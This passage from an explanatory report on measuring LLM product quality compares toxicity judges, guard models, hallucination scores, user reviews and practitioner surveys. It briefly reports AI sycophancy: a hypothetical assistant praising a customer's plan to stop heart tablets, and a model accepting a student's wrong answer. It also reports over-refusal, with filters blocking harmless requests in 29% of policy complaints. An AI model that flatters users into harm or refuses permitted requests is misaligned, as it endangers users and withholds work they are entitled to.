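- *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested detectors on posts about AI. GPT-5.4 mini agreed best with the human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.
- In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), an LLM judge of hate speech agreed with people on 87.6% of 900 texts written by language models. It called 58 harmless texts hateful and missed 19 hateful ones.
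- *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) checked a language model's labels for discussions between programmers. People overturned seven of 200 toxic labels and four of 4,800 non-toxic ones.

The GitHub figures look best partly because the researchers had already excluded cases that a second check marked as doubtful. Their reviewers also judged whether the model's label was right, which may have made them more likely to accept it. Two of the seven false alarms were users showing impatience over an unresolved bug, as a customer might over a missing parcel. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, each judge received the researchers' own definition and rules for borderline cases, so a team's scores might agree less with human labels if it uses a default prompt.

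### A judge that reads "you" as an insult

High agreement with human labels can hide a systematic error. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models' toxicity judgments with crowd labels on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain "you" or a similar word, and 51% of those with four or more such words. Individual human raters flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven language models over-flagged comments containing "you" or similar words to some degree.

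This bias can produce a trend that doesn't exist. People say "you" more often deep in a thread, where they are answering each other. Haiku's labels showed the share of toxic comments rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies, while the crowd's labels showed it falling by 0.12. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person, two-thirds of the false rise disappeared. They also proved that a judge could have a kappa of 0.9 with the human labels and still produce a clear rise or fall.

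Haiku did not over-flag "you" in a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, so it may not make this error with a support assistant. But when a team compares versions of any product, a version that uses more of whatever a judge misreads as toxic will look more toxic, and the judge's overall accuracy won't show why.

Giving the judge more context doesn't reliably help. Kumar and colleagues found that adding the previous comment corrected 35% of GPT-3.5's errors, but they retested only the comments it had misjudged, so they couldn't count new errors caused by the added context. When Yue and Vance showed Haiku the previous comment for every reply, the false rise grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level.

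### Guard models

Guard models tend to raise fewer false alarms than general language models. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four guard models and nine general models on about 200 items from each of seven existing collections, half harmful and half harmless. The items included hostile remarks, dangerous requests and innocent questions that sound dangerous. People had labelled some of the collections, but a group of language models had labelled at least one.

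These are the results for five of the general models:

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 25% |

Llama flagged a sentence by someone who found coming out to their parents hard but freeing. OLMo did not flag the statement that "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur. The wording of the test also affected the results. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", Gemma and OLMo sometimes switched between flagging too much and flagging too little.

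All four guard models flagged a smaller share of harmless items than the general models' average of about a third, but some missed many harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items in a collection that covers 14. It may have applied its own policy correctly to many of those items, but a product team that assumed it covered every kind of unsafe reply would still have let them through.

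Hu also tested whether a model's confidence could show which decisions people should review. If people reviewed the half of the items Gemma was least confident about, its error rate on the rest would fall from 17.3% to 8.4%. OLMo's would still be 24.7%, because it was often confident when it was wrong.

### Harm expressed politely

Suppose a health shop's assistant tells a customer who plans to stop taking heart tablets, "What a brave decision! You know your body better than any doctor." The reply is flattering and dangerous, but it isn't rude and wouldn't make the customer leave the conversation. A toxicity classifier that gave a low score to this reply, or to a warm reply that encourages someone to harm themselves, would be working as intended.

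Welbl and colleagues warned that toxicity is only one aspect of the harm a language model can do. The tests of implicit hostility suggest that toxicity scores can miss even harms that fit their definition when the wording is mild. Perspective misses implicit hate, GPT-4 missed sarcastic attacks, and OLMo did not flag a call to exclude disabled children. Dan and colleagues list condescension and sarcasm among the forms of toxicity that are harder to detect and label.

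Dan and colleagues' survey includes a dataset that deals directly with bad advice, LifeTox, which has about 87,500 English examples of implicit toxicity in situations where people ask for advice. Hu's result for ShieldGemma shows how much harm a guard can miss when its policy covers only a few types. But neither an average over many harms nor a score for rudeness can measure how often the health shop's assistant flatters customers into bad decisions. To find out, the shop would need people with medical knowledge to read the advice.

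### The case for toxicity scores

Welbl and colleagues' averages support a limited use of toxicity scores. Human raters judged the detoxified models less toxic, and Perspective ranked the versions in much the same order as the raters did. A team could reasonably use such a score to notice a large change, for example after switching to a model with much weaker safety training. The score would be less useful for comparing two versions that both produce almost no toxic language.

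People also disagree about toxicity, which limits how well any score can match their judgments. Annotators in Welbl and colleagues' study had an agreement of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, similar to earlier studies. Reading large amounts of abuse can distress annotators, which is a good reason to let software do the first pass.

Perspective's record also looks better compared with the alternatives of its time. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test by Tonneau and colleagues in which Perspective detected hate speech in realistic conditions better than classifiers built by academic researchers, although it did poorly in absolute terms. It was also free and fast, and it covered 18 languages.

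Perspective's reputation for bias comes partly from Jigsaw's openness. Jigsaw itself published the "I am a gay man" finding, then ran a public competition to reduce such errors. It also released training data and model descriptions, which gave outside researchers more to examine. Hartmann and colleagues caution that the amount of criticism doesn't show that Perspective was worse than its closed competitors, because nobody has been able to inspect those as thoroughly.

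## What deployed products and their users show

A labelled dataset can show how well a score detects unsupported or toxic text, but testing whether the score tracks a product's failures requires evidence from the working product. Few published studies compare an offline score, which a team computes on test questions or saved conversations, with what happens to users of the same product. Most of the other evidence comes from researchers who tested products from outside or read users' complaints. Users complain about many problems that hallucination and toxicity scores don't measure, though complaints are a poor guide to how often those problems occur.

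### An encyclopedia whose answers were nearly all faithful

The Danish National Encyclopedia has a question-answering system that draws on about 240,000 articles and declines to answer when its search finds nothing relevant. For *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had three people rate 100 of its responses from 1 to 5. Faithfulness averaged 4.78, and an automated judge gave the same responses an average of 4.82. The annotators' agreement score for faithfulness was only 0.01, barely above chance, but nearly every answer got the same high rating. When ratings vary so little, this score can be near zero even if annotators mostly agree.

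The answers probably did stick to their sources, as the ratings indicated, but a score that hardly varies can't help a team find its bad answers. The main problem was the questions that got no answer at all. To measure this, Hussain and Nielbo ran 1,000 questions from the product's logs through five search methods and counted how often each method found any documents. The table's last two columns give the automated judge's average ratings for the questions that did get an answer.

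| Search method | Questions with documents found | Faithfulness (1–5) | Relevance of answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 62.6% | 4.85 | 3.73 |
| Meaning, with results re-ranked | 62.8% | 4.87 | 3.78 |
| Keywords and meaning | 72.2% | 4.82 | 3.86 |
| Question expanded by a language model | 77.9% | 4.76 | 3.92 |
| Search using a model's imagined answer | 86.4% | 4.84 | 3.97 |

The search method with the best faithfulness rating found nothing for 37% of questions, while the one with the worst rating found nothing for 22%. A team that chose its method by faithfulness would have left more users without an answer. Relevance ratings did rise with the share of questions answered, but the differences were small.

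Questions written by a language model would also have misled the team. On real questions, searching with an imagined answer found documents 14 percentage points more often than the keyword-and-meaning search, but on one set of artificial questions the gap was 33 points. Real users typed a median of 5.5 words, often just a topic such as "human anatomy", and an ordinary keyword search handles many of those queries well. Hussain and Nielbo therefore ran the keyword-and-meaning search first and used a language model only for the 27.8% of questions where that search found nothing. Compared with using an imagined answer every time, this raised the average quality rating from 3.94 to 4.08 and cut the average response time by about a third.

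The quality rating gives every unanswered question the minimum of 1, so the study's conclusion that finding documents matters most follows partly from its own scoring rule. Hussain and Nielbo didn't measure what happened to the users, some of whom may have found the article another way. Declining is also the right response when the encyclopedia has nothing on the subject. Only 25 of the 100 human-rated responses were to real users' questions. But the count of empty searches doesn't depend on any of this, and a team can get it from its logs without a judge.

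### Medical chatbots, popularity and reviews

OpenAI's GPT Store offers versions of ChatGPT that outside developers have customised with their own instructions and tools. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, found 6,233 of these GPTs for medical uses and tested 1,500. For the 1,000 with the most conversations, they found that four hallucination scores were almost uncorrelated with conversation counts (correlations of −0.03 to 0.01) and with the numbers of positive and negative reviews (−0.04 to 0.07). They conclude that users rarely recognise or penalise clinical errors.

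That may be true, but the scores may also be weak evidence of the quality of the answers users received. Each GPT answered one diagnostic scenario from a set of medical exam questions five times. The repeats show how consistent it was on that scenario, but not how well it would do on another. A GPT that plans diets for people with diabetes could get the exam question wrong and still serve its users well.

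Testing on one scenario also makes a score noisy, which pulls its correlations towards zero. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √*s*, where *s* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between GPTs. If *s* were 0.1, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.09. Estimating *s* requires a second scenario. In addition, 70% of the top 1,000 GPTs scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on the main accuracy score, so it varied little.

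That score came from an LLM judge and was the only one of the four that directly assessed accuracy. Two others compared the reply with the text of the question, so a reply that repeated the patient's symptoms and then gave the wrong diagnosis could score well. The fourth was a version of semantic entropy. The paper describes calculating it from the probabilities the model gave to each token, but also says the researchers had no access to those probabilities, so it is unclear what this score measured.

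The review figures are raw counts, and popular GPTs get more reviews of both kinds. The number of conversations had a correlation of 0.9999 with the number of positive reviews and 0.97 with the number of negative reviews. For example, a GPT with 100,000 conversations and 50 negative reviews would have ten times as many negative reviews as one with 1,000 conversations and five, but a tenth of the complaint rate. Only 573 of the 6,233 GPTs had any reviews, so at least 427 of the top 1,000 had none.

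Looking only at the top 1,000 GPTs may also hide a relationship. Ogundoyin and colleagues tested another 250 from the middle of the popularity ranking and 250 from the bottom. Entropy was below 2, which they read as stable, for 79% of the top group, 33% of the middle group and 10% of the bottom group, so that score varied with popularity, whatever it measured. The share with an accuracy score of at least 0.9 did not follow the ranking. It was 70% in the top group, 78% in the middle group and 68% in the bottom group.

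The study therefore gives good reason not to treat popularity in the store as a sign of accuracy, but it can't show whether users noticed errors. Experiments that Müller and colleagues review give better support for the idea that users miss them. People relied too much on confident wrong answers, and help from a language model made them worse at checking claims when the model was convincingly wrong. To test the idea on medical GPTs, doctors would need to judge real conversations, and researchers would then need to compare complaint rates for the good and bad answers.

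### What users call a hallucination

App reviews show which errors annoyed people enough that they wrote about them. *My AI is Lying to Me* (Massenon, Gambo and colleagues, 2025) draws on 3 million reviews of 90 apps with AI features. Keyword filters reduced these to about 20,000 that seemed to describe an AI error. Two researchers then read 1,000 of them and confirmed 350 as reports of hallucination. The table compares the types of complaint with what hallucination scores can detect.

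| Complaint | Share of the 350 reports | Faithfulness score | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | 38% | Detects them if the model's documents don't support them | Detects them if its reference is correct |
| Nonsense or irrelevant replies | 25% | Misses a supported answer to the wrong question | Often has no false claim to find |
| Invented details | 15% | Detects them if the model was given documents | Detects them if its reference covers the subject |
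| Other, such as contradictions, endless repetition, a sudden change of manner or malformed images | 22% | Misses most | Misses most |

Even a perfect factuality score would catch little more than the 53% of reports about wrong facts or invented details. A faithfulness score would probably catch fewer, because many chatbots answer without any documents to check against. Neither score is designed to detect failures like the one described by a reviewer who asked a story generator for a science-fiction plot and got a list of farm animals.

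Massenon and colleagues found 350 hallucination reports in the 1,000 app reviews they read, out of a filtered set of 20,000. They estimate the prevalence at 1.75%, which is 350 divided by 20,000, but this is the minimum for the filtered set because nobody read the other 19,000 reviews. The paper describes the 1,000 reviews in one place as a random sample from each type of app and in another as the ones an algorithm ranked most likely to contain a report. If they were random, the best estimate would be 35%. If they were the top-ranked ones, the true figure is probably between 1.75% and 35%. Either way, the figure is a share of reviews that already sounded like complaints about AI, and can't be converted into a share of wrong answers.

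The filters also influenced the types of complaint found, because they searched for phrases such as "wrong info", "makes no sense" and "made up", which closely match the three most common types. They would probably have dropped a review that said only "it wouldn't let me talk to a person". Reviews that reported a hallucination averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for reviews that mentioned AI without reporting one. But the ranking algorithm favoured reviews with few stars and angry wording, which may explain some of that gap.

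Students use the word "hallucination" just as broadly. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer engineering students for examples. Nearly a quarter of the comments about specific problems concerned wrong or non-existent sources, and 14% concerned replies that were incomplete, too general or irrelevant. Other comments described a model that ignored an attached file, kept returning to a solution that had already failed, or accepted a student's wrong answer rather than disagreeing. A faithfulness score might detect an invented statistic in a summary, but it wouldn't detect an ignored instruction.

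The respondents were senior students on one technical course and were asked only about hallucinations, so the shares don't show how important each problem is to users in general. Still, their answers show that a team can't assume a customer who complains about "hallucination" means what the team's hallucination score measures.

### Complaints about everything else

AlMulla, Assi and Hassan (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps*, studied 1,035,342 reviews of any kind from 171 apps and used a language model to assign one topic to each. Reviews about AI features averaged 4.2 stars, while reviews about other matters, such as payment and technical faults, averaged 2.8. An app's overall rating could therefore fall because of a new subscription price while its answers stayed the same.

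Some of the AI topics, such as creative potential, naturally attract praise, while few people write about payment unless they are annoyed, so the gap doesn't show that the AI features rarely failed. About 18% of reviews in the AI performance topic described problems, including poor memory, inaccurate or inconsistent replies, and slowness. In the content quality topic, 21% were dissatisfied, often because the app hadn't produced what they asked for. Of these problems, a factuality score covers only the inaccurate replies.

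In reviews about content policy, the most common complaint about filters, at 29%, was that they blocked harmless requests. Another 23% objected that they couldn't write mature or violent stories, and only 6% said that the filters let inappropriate content through. A team that uses a toxicity score to block messages may also block harmless ones, and its dashboard would count each block as a success. Many of the reviewed apps are for storytelling and role play, so the balance could be different for a support assistant. Reviews may also understate the benefits of filters, because users don't see when a filter protects them.

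Complaints also vary by product. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify risks that people reported in Reddit discussions of seven chatbots. On average, 61% of each chatbot's reports concerned whether it was accurate and worked consistently, and about 6% of all reports concerned safety. Compared with the overall pattern, ChatGPT had more reports about safety and fairness, Gemini had more about privacy, and Claude had more about security and resilience, particularly unstable service.

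An off-the-shelf hallucination score would cover part of the largest category of complaints about every chatbot but miss much of what distinguished the chatbots from one another. Toxicity scores have the same limitation. For example, one safety complaint was that ChatGPT helped people justify harmful behaviour and blame everyone else, which a toxicity score could miss because the replies can be polite. The figures are shares of the complaints about each product, made by people who choose to discuss chatbots on Reddit, so they can't show which product fails most often.

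A team can also ask its users directly. Müller and colleagues' ten-item questionnaire takes about four minutes and covers sources, reasoning and response to correction as well as accuracy and presentation. In their trial, participants rated the ability to check sources well below factual accuracy (0.18 against 0.34), which fits the students' complaints about invented references. But the ratings measure trust, so the actual errors may have been in other areas.

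### Offline scores compared with live results

An A/B test gives randomly chosen users a new version of a product and compares them with users who keep the old one. If, across many such tests, an offline score improves whenever a live outcome does, the team has direct evidence that the score predicts something users experience.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) studies a chat product whose users can mark a reply with a "love" reaction. The developers trained a model to predict these reactions and used it to score new versions before release. The paper reports a correlation of 0.95 between these offline scores and the change in love reactions in live tests of ten versions. With only ten versions, the plausible range is roughly 0.80 to 0.99, which is still a close relationship. The paper also reports similar results for several other user signals, but not for all of them.

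*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (September 2026) described a similar test on a tool-using assistant. The paper's classifier predicted how much users would engage with the assistant in a session. The researchers fixed all the predictions before any user saw the new version, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the result. The classifier beat the best of five other offline evaluators by 25.7 F1 points. Evaluators for the same product can differ greatly in how well they predict a live result, so a team can't assume that its existing evaluator predicts well.

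Both successful scores were trained to predict a particular response from users, so neither result supports using an off-the-shelf hallucination or toxicity score. More love reactions or higher engagement also do not necessarily mean fewer failures. *BoRP* (2026) notes that a long session can mean the user is absorbed or confused. For example, a customer who asks the retailer's assistant four times to speak to a person would count as highly engaged.

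Support teams can measure outcomes that seem closer to success. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) lists satisfaction surveys, a survey sent right after each contact that asks whether the customer would recommend the company, and the self-service rate, which is the share of requests resolved without staff. The self-service rate depends heavily on how a team defines "resolved". In the retailer's 1,000 conversations, 25 customers asked for a person and didn't get one. If the retailer counts every conversation that ends without a handover as resolved, those 25 failures raise the rate, and fixing the handover would lower it.

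To test an off-the-shelf faithfulness score this way, the retailer could run a series of A/B tests, score both versions of its assistant in each, and check whether the version with the better score also had fewer repeat contacts and disputed refunds. A single test wouldn't be enough, because the score and the outcome could move in the same direction by chance.

### Why user feedback is an imperfect yardstick

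When a score and user feedback disagree, the feedback may be wrong, because users can report only the errors they notice. About 54% of the students' comments on how they spot a hallucination described an impression, such as that a reply seemed illogical, too long or too general. The other 46% described checking the reply, and nearly a third of those comments involved asking the same model again. A model that repeats its mistake would pass that check, as it would pass a semantic entropy test. Impressions work best on clumsy errors, so users may notice a smaller share of errors as models write more fluently.

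Satisfaction can also be unrelated to whether the product did its job. In *GAUGE* (2026), a panel of people rated 150 conversations between simulated customers and agents whose success could be verified. Satisfaction correlated with success at −0.15, too weak to distinguish from no relationship, and 57.5% of the conversations with high satisfaction ratings had failed. Among the conversations rated highly for respect and tone, 63.6% had failed. The raters agreed well with each other, so careless rating probably doesn't explain the result. However, they were rating conversations they had not taken part in, and a real customer whose flight had not been changed might have given lower ratings.

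Users who give feedback also differ from those who don't. Annoyed or delighted users have more reason to respond, and a user who gives up halfway through may never see the survey. A change in the number of complaints can therefore come from a new feedback button or a different mix of users.

Even an honest thumbs-down is ambiguous, because it might refer to the answer, the tone, the delay or the company's policy. *RAGVA* (2025), a paper on engineering assistants that answer from retrieved documents, recommends thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with a space for comments. It also lists identifying problems from large amounts of this feedback as an unsolved challenge.

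These weaknesses can combine, as in the example of the retailer's outdated returns page. In 40 of the retailer's 1,000 conversations, customers get the outdated 60-day answer, are pleased with it, and don't complain. Suppose 10% of the customers in the other 60 failed conversations press thumbs-down, as do 1% of the 900 customers who got acceptable service, for a total of 15. If the retailer then deletes the old page and 10% of the 40 customers press thumbs-down because they dislike the correct answer, the total rises to 19, even though failures fall from 100 to 60.

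| | Before deleting the page | After deleting the page |
|---|---|---|
| Failed conversations | 100 | 60 |
| Thumbs-down from failed conversations | 6 | 6 |
| Thumbs-down from acceptable conversations | 9 | 13 |
| Total thumbs-down | 15 | 19 |

Failures have fallen by 40% and thumbs-downs have risen by 27%. The faithfulness score would barely change, since both answers match the page the assistant was given. Better evidence of the original mistake would come weeks later, when the warehouse refuses a jacket that a customer sent back on day 45. The customer's complaint would probably go to the returns department, and the retailer could trace it to the assistant only if somebody had linked the order to the chat.

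## What product teams report and what they do instead

In three studies, published in 2022, 2024 and 2026, researchers asked people who build language-model systems how they evaluate those systems. Many use automatic scores, but they also rely heavily on reading outputs themselves and on asking users and experts. Some consultants tell teams to stop reporting ready-made scores as a measure of quality.

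### Habits in research and at Microsoft

*Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 18 people who research or build text-generation programs, followed by a survey of 61. Half of the survey respondents worked only in universities, and the study predates ChatGPT. Although 85% of respondents always or often used automatic metrics such as ROUGE, only 50% agreed that such metrics were reliable. More trusted their own reading of the outputs (71%) and data on how people use a working product (89%).

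Many respondents dealt with weak metrics by adding more of them. 54% thought it good practice to use as many automatic metrics as possible, and 57% always or often reused metrics developed for a different task. Of the respondents who paid crowdworkers to rate outputs, 47% usually did so only for models that had already scored well, so a model that people would have preferred could be dropped before anyone read its outputs. Only 30% systematically checked for toxic text, although many interviewees worried about it.

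Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, studied product teams at Microsoft through 26 interviews and a survey with 332 responses, 182 of which covered language-model features. These are some of the problems that respondents reported:

| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Testing takes manual effort | 76.6% |
| Evaluations that use language models are unreliable | 65.6% |
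| Offline and live metrics differ widely | 49.7% |
| The team chooses metrics ad hoc | 46.5% |
| The team lacks proper evaluation | 36.3% |
| The team uses common metrics without checking that they fit | 31.2% |

Van der Maden and colleagues misquote two of these figures, writing that teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% have proper evaluation.

Of the Microsoft respondents, 57% had developed metrics for their own product, often with help from experts such as linguists. Half had tried LLM judges, and nearly all of those found them at least somewhat useful, despite widespread complaints about reliability. The interviews suggest that even an unreliable judge could save time, since some teams used it for a first pass and had a person check its verdicts. Teams also tracked behaviour, such as how often the assistant apologised and whether users kept the text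 it suggested.

Nahar and colleagues emailed 12,878 people, many of whom may never have worked on a language-model feature, and fewer than 3% replied. The survey's percentages are therefore based only on the people who chose to answer, all at one unusually well-equipped company.

### Experts, users and "vibe checks"

Between February and May 2025, Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners at organisations ranging from fewer than five employees to more than 500. Seventeen collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts in the product's field, and 13 ran some kind of automated test. Twelve began with "vibe checks", in which a developer or designer tries the product informally and sees whether the answers seem right. These checks can be fairly systematic. For example, the designer of a creative writing assistant ran similar prompts for different fictional characters, judged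 whether each line sounded like that character, and recorded marks out of ten in a large spreadsheet.

Several participants consulted public benchmarks or leaderboards when choosing a model, but none ran a full benchmark suite to evaluate a product. The paper reports that participants found such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their own purposes, a phrase that came from one engineer at a small process-automation company. That engineer also consulted leaderboards to choose a model, which is consistent because a benchmark can help a team pick a promising model without showing how well the team's own product works.

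Zhou and colleagues worried that people who read outputs rarely follow a formal method, and Nahar and colleagues describe manual testing as a burden. Van der Maden and colleagues see informal checks, or "vibe checks," as a necessary response to systems whose answers vary and often have no single correct version. Their interviews can't settle this disagreement, because a participant's account of a vibe check doesn't show how many failures it caught.

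Some of their examples do show that developers can misjudge what users want. In one test, a user was pleasantly surprised by something the engineers considered a bug. In another, a young Black woman found a training chatbot patronising, though nobody on the team had noticed a problem with its tone. The retailer's staff could miss the assistant's dismissive tone in the same way, particularly if they had written its instructions.

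### A low score and no next step

Seventeen of the 19 participants had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, a problem that van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. In one example, a team at a company that makes case-management software met to decide what to evaluate and found that designers and engineers had been talking about different things. They settled on groundedness, an off-the-shelf idea that product managers could understand and that, according to the researcher who ran the meeting, people "were rejecting the least".

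She then asked what the team would do if the groundedness score came out at 0.5. The best answer she got was that they would monitor trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. The team had chosen the measure as a compromise, and no decision depended on the score.

The gap has two main causes. Some feedback is too vague to show what to fix. A team told that its chatbot is patronising could change the tone, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. A precise score can be just as unhelpful when several parts of the product could have lowered it. If the retailer's groundedness score fell to 0.5, the search step might be fetching irrelevant pages, the assistant might be failing to use relevant ones, or the judge might be marking harmless pleasantries as unsupported.

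Van der Maden and colleagues suggest that before building each component, teams write down its most likely failure, how they would notice it, and what they could change. They also recommend logging what people observe and changing one thing at a time. These suggestions come partly from participants whose teams seemed to cope better, and nobody has tested whether they work elsewhere.

The researchers recruited through professional networks, social media and industry conferences, so the sample probably over-represents people who already cared about evaluation, and the figure of 17 out of 19 can't be generalised to all product teams. Interviews can show why a team ignores a score but not whether the score was wrong, since a team may also ignore an accurate one.

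### The argument against ready-made scores

Hamel Husain, a machine-learning consultant, and Shreya Shankar make the best-known case against generic metrics. *Should I use "ready-to-use" evaluation metrics?* (2025), an entry in *AI Evals*, says that such metrics "waste time and create false confidence". Husain applies this criticism to hallucination scores in his slides for a 2026 talk, *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, listing them under the first pitfall. Some of the argument's premises are stronger than others.

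The strongest premise is that a team can't know what to measure until it knows how its product fails. In *Building eval systems that improve your AI product*, Husain and Shankar (2025) say the most common mistake is to start with fashionable metrics such as hallucination or toxicity, because the list of things a team could measure is endless. Only 12 of the retailer's 100 failures involved an unsupported statement, and the team couldn't have learned that from any score. The premise shows that a team can't assume a score fits its product, but it doesn't prove that the score is a poor fit.

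Users can be unhappy with a product that scores well. In *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, Husain (2025) recalls teams that celebrated a 10% improvement in their "helpfulness score" while their users still struggled with basic tasks. He says such metrics don't correlate with real user problems, but he publishes no correlations. The Danish encyclopedia case is better evidence, because nearly all the answers were faithful but many questions got no answer.

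An instructor on the pair's course complains that buyers often don't know what a ready-made score computes. This matters because scores for the same quality can differ. The two faithfulness scores, for example, would give the same reply 0.8 and 1.0. A team can learn what a score computes by reading its documentation, so this is more a reason to use the scores carefully than to avoid them.

Too many metrics divide a team's attention. Zhou and colleagues found in a survey that many people like to use a lot of metrics, but nobody has measured the harm this does. Some of van der Maden and colleagues' participants instead kept only the few metrics they could act on.

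Finally, Husain argues that a misleading dashboard makes people distrust measurement in general. Once they notice that the numbers don't match what they see in the product, they go back to gut feeling and anecdotes. This could happen with any score that nobody has checked, including one the team built itself.

Together, these premises support the modest rule that a team shouldn't report a ready-made score as a measure of quality before checking it. Husain goes further and calls generic metrics "worse than useless". To show that, someone would have to find that teams that watch such scores build worse products than similar teams that watch nothing.

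Eugene Yan, who writes about building machine-learning systems, reports a similar experience in *Task-Specific LLM Evals that Do & Don't Work*. He finds that off-the-shelf evaluations "barely correlate with application-specific performance" and don't separate good outputs from bad ones well enough to use in a live product. His article gives no correlations from a product either, but it includes a test on a public benchmark of factual errors. An off-the-shelf entailment classifier had an AUROC of 0.56, close to guessing, and reached 0.85 after further training on labelled public examples. The classifier's poor fit to the task seems to have caused most of the trouble, rather than the idea of measuring faithfulness. Yan doesn't reject generic toxicity scores altogether, since he lists the proportion of toxic outputs among the measures he finds useful.

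These writers are not independent sources. Husain and Shankar sell a course, the highest-grossing on the teaching platform Maven according to the introduction to their 2025 article, and wrote the book *Evals for AI Engineers* (2026). Yan calls them friends and offers readers a discount on the course. The same advice also appears outside their circle, for example in *Improve agentic performance with evals and error analysis part 2*, a letter from DeepLearning.AI, though that company sells courses too.

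Their experience still provides some evidence. Husain has worked with more than 30 companies, more than any of the interview studies covered. But companies that hire a consultant to improve an AI product are probably more likely to have a misleading dashboard than companies that never needed a consultant.

Husain and Shankar make an exception for using ready-made scores to find traces worth reading. A team sorts its traces by score, then reads the highest and lowest to look for surprises. *AI Evals* likewise accepts public benchmarks for choosing a starting model. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how teams use the scores. Husain and Shankar object when a team puts a score on a dashboard instead of reading the traces.

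### The case for keeping a generic score

Both sides accept generic scores for screening. Conversations that the retailer's faithfulness score flagged were more than twice as likely to have failed as random conversations. But every failure in the flagged conversations was an unsupported statement, so a team that read only those conversations would miss most of its problems.

Teams can also use a score as a warning before anyone has labelled a conversation. Suppose a fault in the retailer's search step raises unsupported statements overnight from 12 to 100 per 1,000 conversations, and the extra failures all come from conversations that would otherwise have been acceptable. At the score's existing error rates, flags would rise from 39 to about 100. A jump that large is worth investigating even if nobody knows how accurate the score is. At Microsoft, 29.6% of respondents to Nahar and colleagues'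 survey had tried running offline evaluations on a schedule, and 36.4% had tried automatic alerts.

Another reason to keep a generic score is to compare models. A team with 20 candidates can't have an expert read hundreds of replies from each, so it needs a faster way to narrow the list. Godbole and Jia's evaluators often showed differences that human labels didn't confirm, so the team should use the score only to remove clearly bad candidates and have people read replies from the rest.

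Privacy and compliance rules often prevent Microsoft's developers from seeing what commercial customers type or what the model answers. Automatic scores and records of user behaviour may then be their only evidence from live use. Husain recommends artificial test queries for teams that lack real ones. These would help here too, but they would miss any kind of request that nobody thought to include.

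The best argument for a generic score is that reviewers reading a small sample can easily miss rare, serious harm. Suppose one in 1,000 of a product's conversations contains a threat or a slur. A random sample of 100 conversations has a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of containing none. Reviewers would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Suppose a product has 100,000 conversations a month, 100 of them harmful. A toxicity score that catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest would produce about 260 flags, 60 of them correct. Reviewers who read 260 random conversations would have only a 23% chance of finding at least one harmful one. The score is far better for finding harmful conversations, although it would still miss 40 of the 100 and any dangerous advice in polite language.

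### Error analysis, step by step

Error analysis is what Husain and Shankar recommend before any scoring. They adapted it from the way social scientists study interviews, and it needs little more than a spreadsheet:

1. Sample traces. One person who knows the field, such as a lawyer for a legal product, takes about 100. A random sample is the best start. Later samples can favour traces with complaints, unusual length or many tool calls.
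2. Write open notes. For each trace, the expert decides whether the product passed or failed and describes what went wrong, in enough detail for a new employee to understand. If several things went wrong, the expert notes the earliest, because it may have caused the others. Missing features count as well as the model's mistakes, and the search for causes comes later.
3. Group the notes. The expert sorts them into fewer than ten kinds of failure. A language model can suggest groups, but its suggestions are often too vague to use, such as "temporal issues".
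4. Count each group.
5. Choose what to measure. A rare failure that does great harm may come before a common nuisance. The team can repair simple faults at once, write ordinary code to detect failures that follow a clear rule, and build an LLM judge, which it must then validate, for failures that need judgement.

The advice has changed as models have improved. In 2025, Husain and Shankar advised the expert to review about 100 interactions. *AI Evals* now recommends that the expert annotate at least 30 alone, then have an AI agent search a varied pool of about 100 for similar failures. The expert accepts or rejects each of the agent's suggestions. The expert starts alone so that these suggestions don't shape what the expert notices. The review ends when new interactions stop revealing new kinds of failure.

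The newer method saves time, but if an agent picks traces because they are varied or look faulty, the share of them that failed no longer estimates the failure rate across all conversations. The retailer would need a separate random sample for that.

### A published case: the leasing assistant

Husain's usual example is Nurture Boss, a company whose assistant answers tenants and prospective tenants by text, voice and chat on behalf of apartment managers. In the recorded demonstration *How to Master AI Evals*, he reads some of its anonymised traces aloud. The table lists five of the problems he finds, with an assessment of whether a faithfulness score could have detected each one.

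| What the assistant did | Could a faithfulness score flag it? |
|---|---|
| Promised to check on bathroom layouts, then did nothing | Unlikely, since a promise is not a claim about the documents |
| Sent a text message full of formatting symbols | No |
| Had no information about flats with a study, and didn't offer to fetch a person | No, if it really had no information |
| Confirmed a virtual tour, which the property does not offer | Yes, if the score can see which tours exist |
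| Booked a second tour when it said it had moved the first | Yes, if the score can see the tool calls |

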